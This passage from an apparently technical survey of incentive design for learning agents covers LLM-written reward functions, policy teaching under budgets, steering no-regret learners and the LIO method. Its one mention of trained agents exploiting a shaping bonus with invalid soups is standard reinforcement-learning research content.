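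More recent work applies the idea to language models. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) observes that developers usually train a teacher model to solve hard problems, although its job is to produce explanations that students can learn from. The paper proposes a framework that trains the teacher directly for that job. In *Sherpa* (2026), a language model tutors a simulated student in conversation, and its reward depends on how much the student improves.

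### A language model that writes the rewards

A language model acting as the teacher may not need hundreds of practice students if it already knows something about the task. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write reward functions, as short programs, for pairs of learners that had to cooperate.

Two of the three tasks came from Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make and deliver soup. In the layout called Forced Coordination, only one chef, the supplier, can reach the ingredients, so it has to pass them to the other, the cook. In the third task, two agents forage for food. Urgun and Gungor compared five sources of reward:

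- the task reward alone
- extra rewards written by hand
- a search modelled on an earlier system called Eureka, in which the language model revises its programs using summary statistics from training
- a language-model agent that can also run short training tests
- the same agent with an incentive module, which measures which actions a reward program favours and how it divides credit between the two learners

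The searches had equal training budgets of about six full training runs each. The table shows the average task reward over five newly trained pairs of learners, without the extra rewards.

| Source of reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages (second kitchen) | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
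| Agent without module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The agent with the module came first in all three tasks, but the evidence for its lead is modest. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for its advantage over the handwritten reward ran from −8.8 to 50.3. After twice as much training, the intervals for its advantage over all three alternatives included zero. The module showed little benefit in the second kitchen, because the agent without it found much the same repair.

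The module's contribution is clearest in Forced Coordination. The game's built-in extra rewards gave a chef 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that didn't follow the recipe. Chefs trained on these rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all invalid, including 386 that contained a single onion. The module measured this preference for invalid soups, and the language model responded by penalising them. The chefs then delivered nothing. When the language model also gave both chefs credit for putting useful ingredients in the pot, the return in a trial run rose to 110.7. Further changes, including credit to the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup, raised it to 128.7.

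Reward programs like these usually lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping gives, that the best policy stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes this about its own generated rewards. To guard against the problem, Urgun and Gungor choose the final program by task reward alone, so a program that teaches the chefs to collect bonuses for bad soup won't be chosen.

They also tested whether it matters who gets the extra reward. When the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the selected program gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. The test gave all 6 to the cook. The average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients placed per episode fell from 13.8 to 2.1. Both chefs needed soups to be delivered, but beginners almost never deliver one, and without a share of the extra reward the supplier stopped supplying.

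## Policy teaching: a limited budget and a student with its own goals

When the student's goals differ from the teacher's, the incentives have to make up for what the student gives up, and the teacher usually has a limited budget. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this problem policy teaching. In their main example, a child walking home from school would rather go to the park and stay there. The parents want the child home, preferably without a stop at the park, and can offer limited rewards such as money for a snack.

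### Three limits on the incentives

The student receives a reward R(s) in each state s. The teacher chooses an incentive Δ(s) for each state, and the student then follows the best policy for the sum, R(s) + Δ(s). This student is a planner that knows the task, so it skips the slow trial and error of a Q-learner. If it follows the policy π, the incentives it will collect on average from state s onwards are

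V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V_Δ(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. Zhang and Parkes limit the incentives in three ways:

- Expected spending stays within a cap: V_Δ(start) ≤ D_max.
- No single incentive is too large: Δ(s) ≤ Δ_max.
- There are no punishments: Δ(s) ≥ 0.

The cap discounts later payments. With the discount factor of 0.7 used in the experiments, an incentive of 2 that the child collects three steps after leaving school counts as about 0.69 toward the cap.

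The teacher has its own reward for each state, G(s), and wants the student to follow the policy with the largest discounted total of G. In the main version, the budget is separate from G and the teacher gains nothing by saving it, so it would spend all of it for the slightest improvement. In a variation, the incentive it gives the student, Δ(s), is subtracted from the teacher's own reward, which becomes G(s) − Δ(s).

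### Why the best affordable policy is hard to find

The problem is easy if the teacher has already decided on a policy. Once the policy is fixed, its value to the student is a weighted sum of rewards and incentives, and the teacher can work out the weights. The student will follow the policy if no single departure from it pays. So for every state s and every other action a, the teacher needs

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

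where Q includes the incentives and assumes that the student returns to the policy after one departure. The small margin ε rules out ties. These conditions are linear in the incentives, and so is the expected spending. As Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, show, the cheapest incentives are therefore the solution to a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large.

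It is much harder to find the policy within the teacher's budget that is worth most to the teacher. With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion. Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a policy-teaching problem. Suppose the student comes to three tasks in turn and can do or skip each one. Skipping a task gives no reward to the student or the teacher.

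| Task | Cost to the student | Worth to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 |

The student does a task only if the incentive covers its cost. With a budget of 5, the teacher can pay for A and B, which are worth 7 together, or for C, which is worth 6. It cannot afford C along with either of the others. A and B are therefore the best choice, although a teacher that started with the most valuable task would pick C and have 1 left over that buys nothing. Three tasks have only eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. A fast method for policy teaching would also be a fast method for every knapsack problem, and nobody has found one. (In the proof, the costs and values grow with each step to cancel out the discounting.)

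The choice also depends on who pays for the incentives. If they came out of the teacher's own reward, A and B together would leave it with 7 − 5 = 2, and C alone would leave it with 6 − 4 = 2, so it would have no reason to prefer either option. Without a budget cap, it would pay for all three tasks and keep 13 − 9 = 4.

Zhang and Parkes solve the problem exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state and using standard optimisation software. On a desktop computer of the time, this took about 20 seconds for a task with 16 states and four to seven minutes for one with 20 states.

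### Approximate answers

The problem becomes easier in some tasks if the teacher can go slightly over budget. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for taking certain roads. The bonuses come from an outside budget, which caps the total offered, including any bonuses the student doesn't collect. Suppose that bonuses for tasks A, B and C add up to 9, and that a student meets only one of the tasks, each with a probability of one third. The teacher would spend 3 on average, which is within a cap of 5 on expected spending, but a cap of 5 on the total offered would rule out offering all three bonuses.

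In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the student's favourite route is worth 8 to the student and 2 to the teacher. Another route is worth 7 to the student and 3.5 to the teacher. A bonus of 1 for taking the second route makes the two equally good for the student, and the paper assumes that the student breaks ties in the teacher's favour. A slightly larger bonus would make this assumption unnecessary, while a bonus of less than 1 would not change the student's choice. With the bonus of 1, the teacher gains 1.5 and the student still gets 8.

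In larger tasks where only one route leads to each state, the cheapest bonuses also leave the student exactly as well off as before. The bonus needed in one state does not depend on the bonuses further along, so the teacher can work backwards from the end. If the teacher may exceed its budget by, say, 1%, it can quickly find bonuses that serve it at least as well as the best ones within the original budget. Ben-Porat and colleagues have a similar method for tasks without randomness that last a fixed number of steps.

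Approximation does not always help, though. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) considers a teacher that wants to rule out certain actions, such as walking on grass, but otherwise wants the student to do well at its own task. Many policies avoid the grass, and the teacher has to choose which of them to encourage. Even if the teacher ignores how well the student does, finding incentives close to the cheapest is NP-hard. A fast method might have to accept an error that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state–action pairs.

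In the simulation, a step on grass is worth 10 to the student and an ordinary step −1. The student can reach either of two goals, and the route that avoids the grass and is best for the student leads to its usual goal. Each solution was scored by the size of the changes in reward minus the student's original reward, so lower was better. A search method found that directing the student to the other goal lowered the score from 9.46 to 7.92.

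Nobody funds a budget in the work of Banihashem and colleagues. They measure cost by the size of the change in the student's rewards, so lowering a reward by 1 counts the same as raising it by 1. This measure suits a programmer who wants to alter a reward function as little as possible, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone would have to pay.

### Finding out what the student wants

All these methods require the teacher to know the student's rewards. The student's policy must be the best one for its rewards, so watching the student gives some information about them, but it does not show how large they are. If a shopper leaves without buying a car, the discount needed to change their mind might have been $5 or $5,000. Asking may not help, because the student may not know the answer and has no obligation to give one.

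Zhang and Parkes have the teacher experiment instead:

1. The teacher guesses a set of rewards that fits everything the student has done so far, and for which some affordable incentives would lead to a better policy than any seen yet.
2. It offers those incentives and watches.
3. If the student does something else, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour also rules out similar guesses. If the student behaves as predicted, the teacher records the improvement.
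4. It repeats this until no remaining guess offers an improvement.

The process always ends, and the result is within a chosen tolerance of the best policy that the teacher could reliably have brought about.

The number of rounds depends on how the teacher guesses. Zhang and Parkes show in the companion paper that if the teacher has one policy in mind and always guesses the centre of the remaining possibilities, each failed offer eliminates at least 37% of them. Ten failures therefore leave at most about 1%. The exact centre is hard to compute, so in practice they choose a guess well inside the remaining region and incentives that should work by a wide margin. In simulations of an advertiser who wants a website to arrange its links in a certain way, this method took about ten rounds for tasks with up to 100 states.

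The experiments tested the search for the best affordable policy on the walk home. The child valued reaching home at 1 to 2 and the park at 0.5 to 1.5, disliked the road, and discounted later rewards. The budget was usually enough to bring the child home after a visit to the park, but rarely enough to make the child skip the park. Across ten random versions of the problem at each size, the best method of choosing guesses took fewer than seven rounds on average.

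The teacher checks the cap against the policy it predicts, so a student that does something else may collect more than the cap allows. Counting rounds also leaves out what the teacher spends during them. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) includes this cost of searching. Its teacher might be a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and wants to minimise the combined cost of the heating and any incentives, which the landlord also pays.

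Suppose the tenant's usual setting costs the landlord 10 a month and a lower setting costs 4. The tenant needs a payment of either 1 or 3 a month to accept the lower setting, and the landlord considers these equally likely. An offer of 3 always works and brings the monthly cost to 7. An offer of 1 brings it to 5 if the tenant accepts but leaves it at 10 otherwise, an average of 7.5. With one month left, the landlord should offer 3. With two months left, the landlord should try 1 first. The total cost is then 10 if the tenant accepts and 17 if the landlord has to offer 3 in the second month. The average is 13.5, compared with 14 for offering 3 in both months.

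Reddi and Brunskill compared this kind of planning with two simpler methods in simulations with three alternative actions and five sizes of incentive. A teacher that always minimised the next month's expected cost did nearly as well when little time remained, but fell well behind over longer periods. A teacher that first determined every price did badly over short periods because it had no time left to use what it had learned.

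### Students that hold out for more

Now suppose the tenant would accept 1 but knows how the landlord chooses offers. It refuses in the first month, so the landlord offers 3 in the second. The tenant ends up 2 ahead, whereas accepting 1 twice would only have covered its costs. The landlord pays 17 instead of 10. If every tenant does this, the landlord learns nothing from the first offer and would do better to offer 3 in both months and pay 14 in total.

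Reddi and Brunskill prove that a teacher that raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance will get honest responses if there is only one decision to make, but that a student that expects further offers may gain by misleading it.

Zhang and Parkes avoid this by assuming that the student is "myopically rational", meaning that it plans ahead within its task but ignores how its behaviour will affect later offers. Without this assumption, a child who would come home for a small snack could keep going to the park until the snack got bigger. The parents would then rule out the child's real preferences, and might offer a bigger snack than necessary or wrongly conclude that their budget was too small to bring the child home. In a footnote, Zhang and Parkes say that a simple rule can still teach a strategic student the target behaviour if the student is patient enough and the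 budget is large enough, but they do not give the rule.

The student may be able to exploit the teacher without understanding it. A trial-and-error learner that gives weight to later rewards could learn that refusing tends to bring better offers, much as some of the simulated dogs learned loops that earned praise.

### A list of possible students

A teacher may know what kinds of student exist without knowing which kind it has. A shop, for example, may know from past sales that its customers fall into a few groups. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) studies a teacher in this position that pays for its own incentives and has no spending cap. The teacher wants to lead any of these students to a target at the lowest worst-case cost.

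Suppose the target is two steps away. One type of student needs 2 for the first step and 3 for the second, and the other needs 1 and then 4. A teacher that sets its offers in advance has to offer 2 and then 4, so it pays 6. A teacher that adapts can start by offering 1. If the student accepts, the teacher offers 4 next. If the student refuses, the teacher raises the offer to 2 and then offers 3. Either way it pays 5.

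Adapting the offers saves money but makes the best plan much harder to find, because each offer can depend on everything that has happened so far. Savas and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than the knapsack problem. If the teacher fixes the offers in advance, the problem is only about as hard as the knapsack problem. If one type of student always demands the most, the teacher can plan for that type alone with a linear program. The students in their model consider only the next reward, so none of them refuses an offer in the hope of a better one.

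### A student that is still learning its own preferences

A refusal is harder to interpret if the student does not yet know what it likes. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the example of an electricity company that pays another firm to reserve battery storage. The firm is still learning how profitable each amount of storage is, and the electricity company sees only the amount the firm chooses.

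The teacher estimates the student's rewards by finding values that come closest to making all the student's past choices the best ones, given the incentives offered at the time. It can learn only the differences in reward between options, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change any choice. It sometimes offers random incentives to learn more about the student. Otherwise, it offers the smallest incentive it estimates will work, plus a safety margin that shrinks over time.

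The teacher cannot learn the student's preferences until the student has mostly learned them itself. Dogan and colleagues guarantee that the teacher's average loss per round, compared with a teacher that knows everything from the start, eventually approaches zero. But the guaranteed limit on this loss falls slowly, and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Every incentive the teacher offers is subtracted from its own reward, including incentives for options the student does not choose. This student, too, does not try to work out how the teacher sets the incentives.

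### Several students and the problem of envy

Paying each student only what it needs can seem unfair. Suppose one student loses 1 by doing the target behaviour and another would do it without payment. The cheapest plan pays the first 1 and the second 0. In *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues look for plans in which no student would prefer another's incentives to its own.

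A teacher that can punish always has such a plan, which is to threaten every student with the same large fine for any departure from the target behaviour. The loss falls on the reluctant student, as it does with any threat that works.

A fair plan may be impossible if the teacher can only give bonuses. In the counterexample by Gan and colleagues, two students have the same rewards but different discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5. The teacher wants them to stay in one state, X, forever, and to stop immediately if they start in another state, Y. A student earns a reward of 1 each time it moves between X and Y, so the teacher must offer a bonus x for every step spent in X and a single bonus y for stopping in Y.

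The patient student values the repeated bonus at 10x, so it will stop in Y only if y is at least 9x + 1. The impatient student values the repeated bonus at only 2x, so it will stay in X only if y is at most 4x − 2. The patient student therefore needs a single bonus that is large compared with its repeated bonus, while the impatient student needs one that is small compared with its repeated bonus. But to prevent envy, the patient student's repeated bonus must be at least as large as the impatient student's, and the impatient student's single bonus must be at least as large as the patient student's. No set of bonuses meets all these conditions. If the students have the same discount factor, a fair plan with bonuses alone always exists.

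Under the stricter definitions of envy, requiring fairness may multiply the minimum cost of a plan by a factor proportional to the number of students. Gan and colleagues, like Banihashem and colleagues, measure cost by the size of the changes in reward, so a large fine adds to the cost even if nobody ever pays it.

An envy-free plan also removes one reason for a student to mislead the teacher. If a tenant prefers the offer meant for its own type to those meant for other types, it gains nothing by pretending to be another type. So the landlord can present all the offers at once and let the tenant choose.

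## Promises that need not be paid, and why learners still have to be paid something

The teachers in the last section paid a student for doing what they wanted, but a teacher can sometimes arrange its offers so that it owes a payment only if somebody does something else. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies this for an outsider that wants to influence a game but can only promise non-negative payments for particular outcomes. The outsider cannot change the game's rules, forbid a choice or fine anyone.

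### Two promises that cost nothing

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The agents do best by splitting up, but nothing determines which of them should take the slow provider.

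The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. The table shows what the agents would then get, with agent 1 first.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 chooses (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and agent 2 does better with the slow one (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers and get 6 and 4, and the outsider has to pay neither promise. Promises of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would have been enough, but the larger ones cost no more because they are never paid.

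Agent 2 might object to always getting the slow provider. The outsider could instead toss a coin, tell each agent privately which provider to use, and promise a large payment to an agent that follows this advice when the other does not. A more general result of Monderer and Tennenholtz on private recommendations shows that this is also free.

### The price of an outcome

The k in the title is the most that the outsider actually has to pay, provided that no player makes a choice that another choice dominates. For a single wanted outcome z, the lowest possible k is

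k(z) = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff before any promises, zᵢ is the choice the outsider wants from that player, and z₋ᵢ means everyone else does what the outsider wants. The maximum runs over all the player's possible choices xᵢ. So the outsider finds the most each player could gain by being the only one to depart from z, and adds up these gains.

The outsider can't pay less than this, because when the others comply, each player must do at least as well by making the choice the outsider wants as by making any other. The outsider must also make that choice attractive when the others don't comply. This may take large promises, but the outsider never has to pay them because that situation doesn't arise.

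The sum is zero if and only if no player can gain by changing only their own action, so the outcomes an outsider can secure for free are the Nash equilibria. Splitting up was already an equilibrium for the two agents, and the promises only ruled out the other things they might have done.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so an outsider who wants it has to pay for it. Each player could gain 1 by defecting alone, so the outsider pays each player 1 when both cooperate, for a total of 2. The outsider also promises slightly more than 1 to a player that cooperates while the other defects, but never has to pay this because both players cooperate.

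When both players cooperate instead of defecting, their joint reward from the game rises from −4 to −2. The outsider spends 2 a round to produce this gain of 2, and has to keep spending it for as long as it wants cooperation. An outsider that valued the players' rewards as much as its own money would only break even. If each act of cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, the joint gain would be 4 and the outsider would still spend only 2.

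### What the outsider has to be able to rely on

The players have to believe that the outsider will pay, and the outsider has to see what they choose. It may also need to know what they know. Suppose a player privately learns which of two games it is in, and the outsider wants it to choose U in the first and D in the second. If the other player makes a particular move, U is worth 0 and D is worth 7 in the first game, while U is worth 5 and D is worth 4 in the second. The outsider would have to promise at least 7 more for U than for D in the first game, and at least 1 more for D than for U in the second. But it doesn't know which game the player is in, so it has to make the same promises in both, and no promises, however large, can meet both requirements.

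The players also have to understand the offer well enough to avoid dominated choices. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that if something in the system can fail, the outsider may have to pay promises it expected never to pay. A student that explores keeps producing such failures. Suppose both agents in the service example have learned the right choice but still take the wrong provider on one step in twenty, like the Q-learner at the lever. Both will then be on the fast provider in nearly 5% of rounds, and both on the slow one equally often. The outsider pays 0.95 a round on average with promises of 10, and about 0.24 with promises of just over 1 and 4. The size of a promise therefore matters even if the outsider expected never to pay it.

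### Students that go by experience

Such offers pose a further difficulty for learners, which may have to receive a payment before it affects them. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag and 0.6 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 0.7 and the other gets nothing. The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare.

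An outsider could promise 0.7 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag would then be the better choice whatever the other hunter did, so two hunters who understood this would both hunt stag, and the outsider would pay nothing. But two trial-and-error learners used to hunting hare will keep hunting it until one of them happens to try stag. The outsider then has to pay that learner every time it hunts stag alone, until the other joins it.

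To say how much such payments might come to, one needs some assumption about how the students learn. Much of the theory assumes only that they are no-regret learners. A student's regret after T rounds is

regret(T) = (total from the best single choice in hindsight) − (total it actually got)

Both totals include incentives and assume the other players acted as they actually did. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the others do. For many learning methods, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. One such method, multiplicative weights, makes a choice exponentially more likely the more reward it would have brought so far. A Q-learner that never stops exploring is not a no-regret learner, because its random choices continue to reduce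 its reward.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026, first presented in 2024), Zhang, Farina and colleagues ask whether a teacher can lead such students to an equilibrium of its choice. The teacher knows the game and a limit on the students' regret, watches them play, and can add non-negative payments in each round. It succeeds if the average payment per round and the gap between the actual outcomes and those of the target equilibrium both approach zero over time. They call this the steering problem.

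### Why a fixed sum is not enough

The target is an equilibrium, so students that understood the teacher's promises would need no payment. But Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total payment is always enough for no-regret learners.

Suppose the total is 100 and the game has two equilibria, A and B. The teacher wants B, and the proof constructs a pair of students that defeats the teacher. For the first 10,000 rounds, the students play some equilibrium of the game with that round's incentives included, so they have no regret. After that, they play A whenever it is still an equilibrium with the incentives on offer. When it isn't, the teacher must be offering one of them more than 0.5 to leave A, and the students choose moves that collect more than 0.5 from the teacher.

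The teacher can afford this at most 200 times. Even if the students do as badly as possible in those rounds, their regret stays within the proof's limit, which is twice the square root of the number of rounds and has already reached 200. Once the money runs out, the students play A forever.

These students are contrived, and the proof does not show that every learner has to be paid forever. Many learners that had settled on B would stay there without further payment, since no student gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. But a teacher that knows only that its students have no regret can't put a limit on its total spending.

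### A bonus that shrinks with time

The teacher can succeed if its total spending may grow, even if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For games in which each player makes a single choice, Zhang, Farina and colleagues take the free promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz and add a small bonus, α. With all rewards from the game between 0 and 1, a student gets

- α if everyone plays the target
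- 1 + α if it plays the target and somebody else does not
- nothing if it departs from the target itself

The extra 1 covers whatever the student might lose when the others depart from the target. The bonus makes the target better than any other choice by at least α in every round, so the student's regret grows by at least α each time the student departs from it. Without the bonus, another choice would sometimes be just as good as the target, and a no-regret learner could keep making it.

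This limits the number of departures. Suppose two students play 10,000 rounds and each has regret of at most 100. With a bonus of 0.1, each can depart at most 1,000 times. The teacher pays each student at most 1,000 in bonuses and at most another 1,000 in compensation for the other student's departures. A bonus of 0.5 would cut the limit to 200 departures but could cost 5,000 per student in bonuses alone. A bonus of 0.01 would cost at most 100 per student in bonuses, but it would allow students to depart in every round.

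The best compromise is to offer a smaller bonus in a longer game. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, the average payment and the gap from the target can both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the teacher would pay 0.1 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.05 a round over 160,000, so its total payment would still rise from 1,000 to 8,000.

### When the teacher sees only the path of play

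In a game with several moves, such as poker, a teacher that watches a round sees only the moves the students make, not what they would have done in situations that never came up. If it could see their whole plans, it could steer them as quickly as before, with a fixed cap on the payment in any one round. When it sees only the moves they make, no fixed cap works in every game.

The counterexample is a larger stag hunt with 100 players. Each round is one of 101 equally likely situations. In 100 of them, one player chooses alone and gets 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the remaining situation, the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses hare, the round ends and nobody gets anything. If all choose stag, each gets 1. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, and everyone choosing hare is another.

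If all the players currently choose hare, the teacher has to persuade them to switch to stag. It could pay a player for choosing stag alone, but players also do this in the target equilibrium, so it would have to keep paying. Otherwise, it can reward a switch only in the group situation, when the player goes first and chooses stag and the next player chooses hare. This happens once in 10,100 rounds, whereas a player who switches loses 0.5 once in 101 rounds. The payment therefore has to exceed 50, in a game where no reward is larger than 1. With more players, it would have to be even larger.

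Steering is possible again if the cap can grow with the length of the game. The teacher pays every student a small bonus if all of them followed the target along the path of play. If any student deviated, the teacher pays a large amount to each student that followed the target. The teacher cannot make the target the best choice regardless of what the others do, so a student's reason to comply depends partly on the others already complying. The proof relies on balancing the two payments so that the students still learn to follow the target.

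| What the teacher sees | Cap on a single payment | Average payment | Gap from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice, or whole plans | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Only the path of play | Fixed | No general method exists | No general method exists |
| Only the path of play | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |

Halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds in the first row and 256 times as many in the last. These are worst-case guarantees, and real learners may be much easier to steer. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the path-of-play method on students that used CFR+, a standard no-regret method for games like poker. In most of the games, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the students exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds.

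All of this applies to targets in which each player makes a definite choice. If the target requires the players to choose at random, payments alone may not be enough, and the teacher also has to give private advice, as in the coin toss between providers. Following the advice is a definite choice, so the teacher can reward it.

### Teachers that do not know what the students want

A teacher that doesn't know the students' rewards can't tell which outcomes are equilibria, and so can't tell which ones it can get almost for free. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the teacher can learn this from how the students respond to payments. Simply raising the payment for one choice until the student switches, as the landlord did with the tenant, can fail with a no-regret learner because earlier payments still affect what it does. If a student has already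 done much better than it would have by sticking to any single choice, it can play almost anything for a long time and still have no regret.

In their method for a single student, the teacher starts by paying 1 for every choice. After each round, it lowers the payment for the choice the student made and raises the others, keeping the sum the same. The student keeps moving towards whichever choice is now best, and over time the average payments make all its choices equally good. If the student values A at 0.6 more than B, the payments will average 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, so the teacher can infer the difference. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds and four times as much money.

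The teacher then steers the students with payments that include a margin for the remaining error. It subtracts all payments from its own reward, so it may keep paying for an outcome that is not an equilibrium if the outcome is worth more to it than the payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, a teacher that valued the players' joint reward would have no reason to keep paying for cooperation, because the payments would equal the gain in joint reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the teacher's average result approaches the best it could achieve knowing the game, with a shortfall that shrinks like T^(−1/4).

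Being able to pay matters a great deal. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a teacher that cannot pay its student and can influence it only through its own moves in the game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that such a teacher cannot in general discover what the student wants unless it knows how the student learns or the game has a convenient structure.

Yorulmaz and Başar extend the idea to games with several moves in which the teacher sees only the path of play. Their teacher spends some rounds testing what the students want and the rest steering them, and improves its advice as it learns. The average payment shrinks roughly like T^(−1/8) and the gap from the target like T^(−1/4). This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open, but under the stronger assumption that the teacher gives each test its own label and the students learn separately under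 each one. The teacher also has to test every combination of the players' possible plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt, the students began to follow the teacher's advice after the first few updates. The teacher at first recommended the two choices about equally often and took longer to settle on stag. In ten runs of a simplified poker game, average payments and gaps also fell after an unsettled start. But these averages include only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the teacher paid during its tests.

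### When one of the players pays

The payments in these steering problems come from an outsider. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let the players fund them instead. Each player has a learning agent that plays for it, and decides beforehand what its agent will pay the others for each outcome. For a player that wants to bring about outcome z, the long-run cost per round is

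cost = k(z) − (the payer's own share of k(z)) + (a learning cost that shrinks towards zero)

The payer's own share drops out because the payer does not have to pay itself. The payer can commit its agent to z by promising the others a large sum if the agent does anything else. Once the agent has learned to avoid triggering this payment, the payer hardly ever has to make it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could secure mutual cooperation by paying the other player 1 per round, but it would end up with −2, no better than under mutual defection. It does better by defecting and paying the other player just over 1 to cooperate, which leaves it with slightly less than −1 and the other player with slightly more than −2. Kolumbus and colleagues find that in a wide range of games, at least one player gains by paying.

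Someone outside the deal may bear the cost. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and the winner pays its own bid. If both agents use learning algorithms from a common no-regret class and don't pay each other, the first ends up winning at a price of about 0.5. If the first pays the second 0.25 whenever the second bids zero, the first's average gain rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the second's from 0 to about 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls by more than half.

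The formula includes a learning cost because, as Kolumbus and colleagues put it, the agents do not reason about the payments but learn to respond to them. The teacher would not have to pay this cost if the learners understood the offer. The cost per round shrinks over time, but the total has no fixed limit when the learners may use any no-regret algorithm. Understanding the offer would not reduce k(z). In the prisoner's dilemma, a player needs a payment of at least 1 per round for as long as the teacher wants it to cooperate, whether it reads the contract or learns by trial and error.

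## The lever and the door: learning to pay another learner

Most of the teachers in the last section follow a payment rule that somebody worked out in advance. In 2020, Yang and colleagues introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which the teacher starts with arbitrary incentives and learns what to pay while the student learns what to do. Researchers have since made such teachers pay in full, had an outside planner pay instead, and compared newer methods with LIO.

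### Why paying looks like a mistake

The simplest test of LIO is the asymmetric Escape Room, the lever-and-door game from the start of the report. The student loses 1 by pulling the lever, which opens a door worth 10 to the teacher, for a combined reward of 9. The teacher loses reward at every step until the door opens, but the student does best to stay where it is unless another agent rewards it for pulling the lever.

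If the teacher is given an extra action, such as handing the student 2, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it not to use that action, because the learning rule credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Suppose the student happens to pull the lever while exploring. The door is now open whether or not the teacher pays, so the teacher ends the episode with 10 if it pays nothing and 8 if it pays. The benefit of paying comes in later episodes, when the student has updated its policy and pulls the lever more often.

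*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem with an outside planner making the payments. If the payments are too small to offset the penalty for pulling the lever, nobody gets through the door, and the planner gets no evidence that larger payments would work. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to pay only by luck, because it has to make a payment that changes the student's behaviour and then happen to repeat that payment in the episode when the benefit arrives. It succeeded in one of eight runs of Escape Room, and that run used the same random seed that the researchers had used for tuning.

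A teacher could also wait to see the effect of its payments before learning from them. Yang and colleagues tried a "two-timescale" teacher, which keeps its payment policy fixed for many episodes of the student's training, then learns only from its average reward in test episodes at the end. This connects the payments to their results, but the teacher can update its policy only once per block of episodes.

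### Learning from the next episode

LIO shortens the wait to a single update by the student. A LIO agent has two separate neural networks. One is its ordinary policy. The other, the incentive function, takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and gives each of the others a reward between zero and a fixed ceiling. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and the teacher's incentive function rewards the student as it acts.
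2. The student updates its policy from its total reward, including the incentives, as any policy-gradient learner would.
3. The agents play a second episode, in which the student follows its updated policy.
4. The teacher adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for the incentives it gave in the first.

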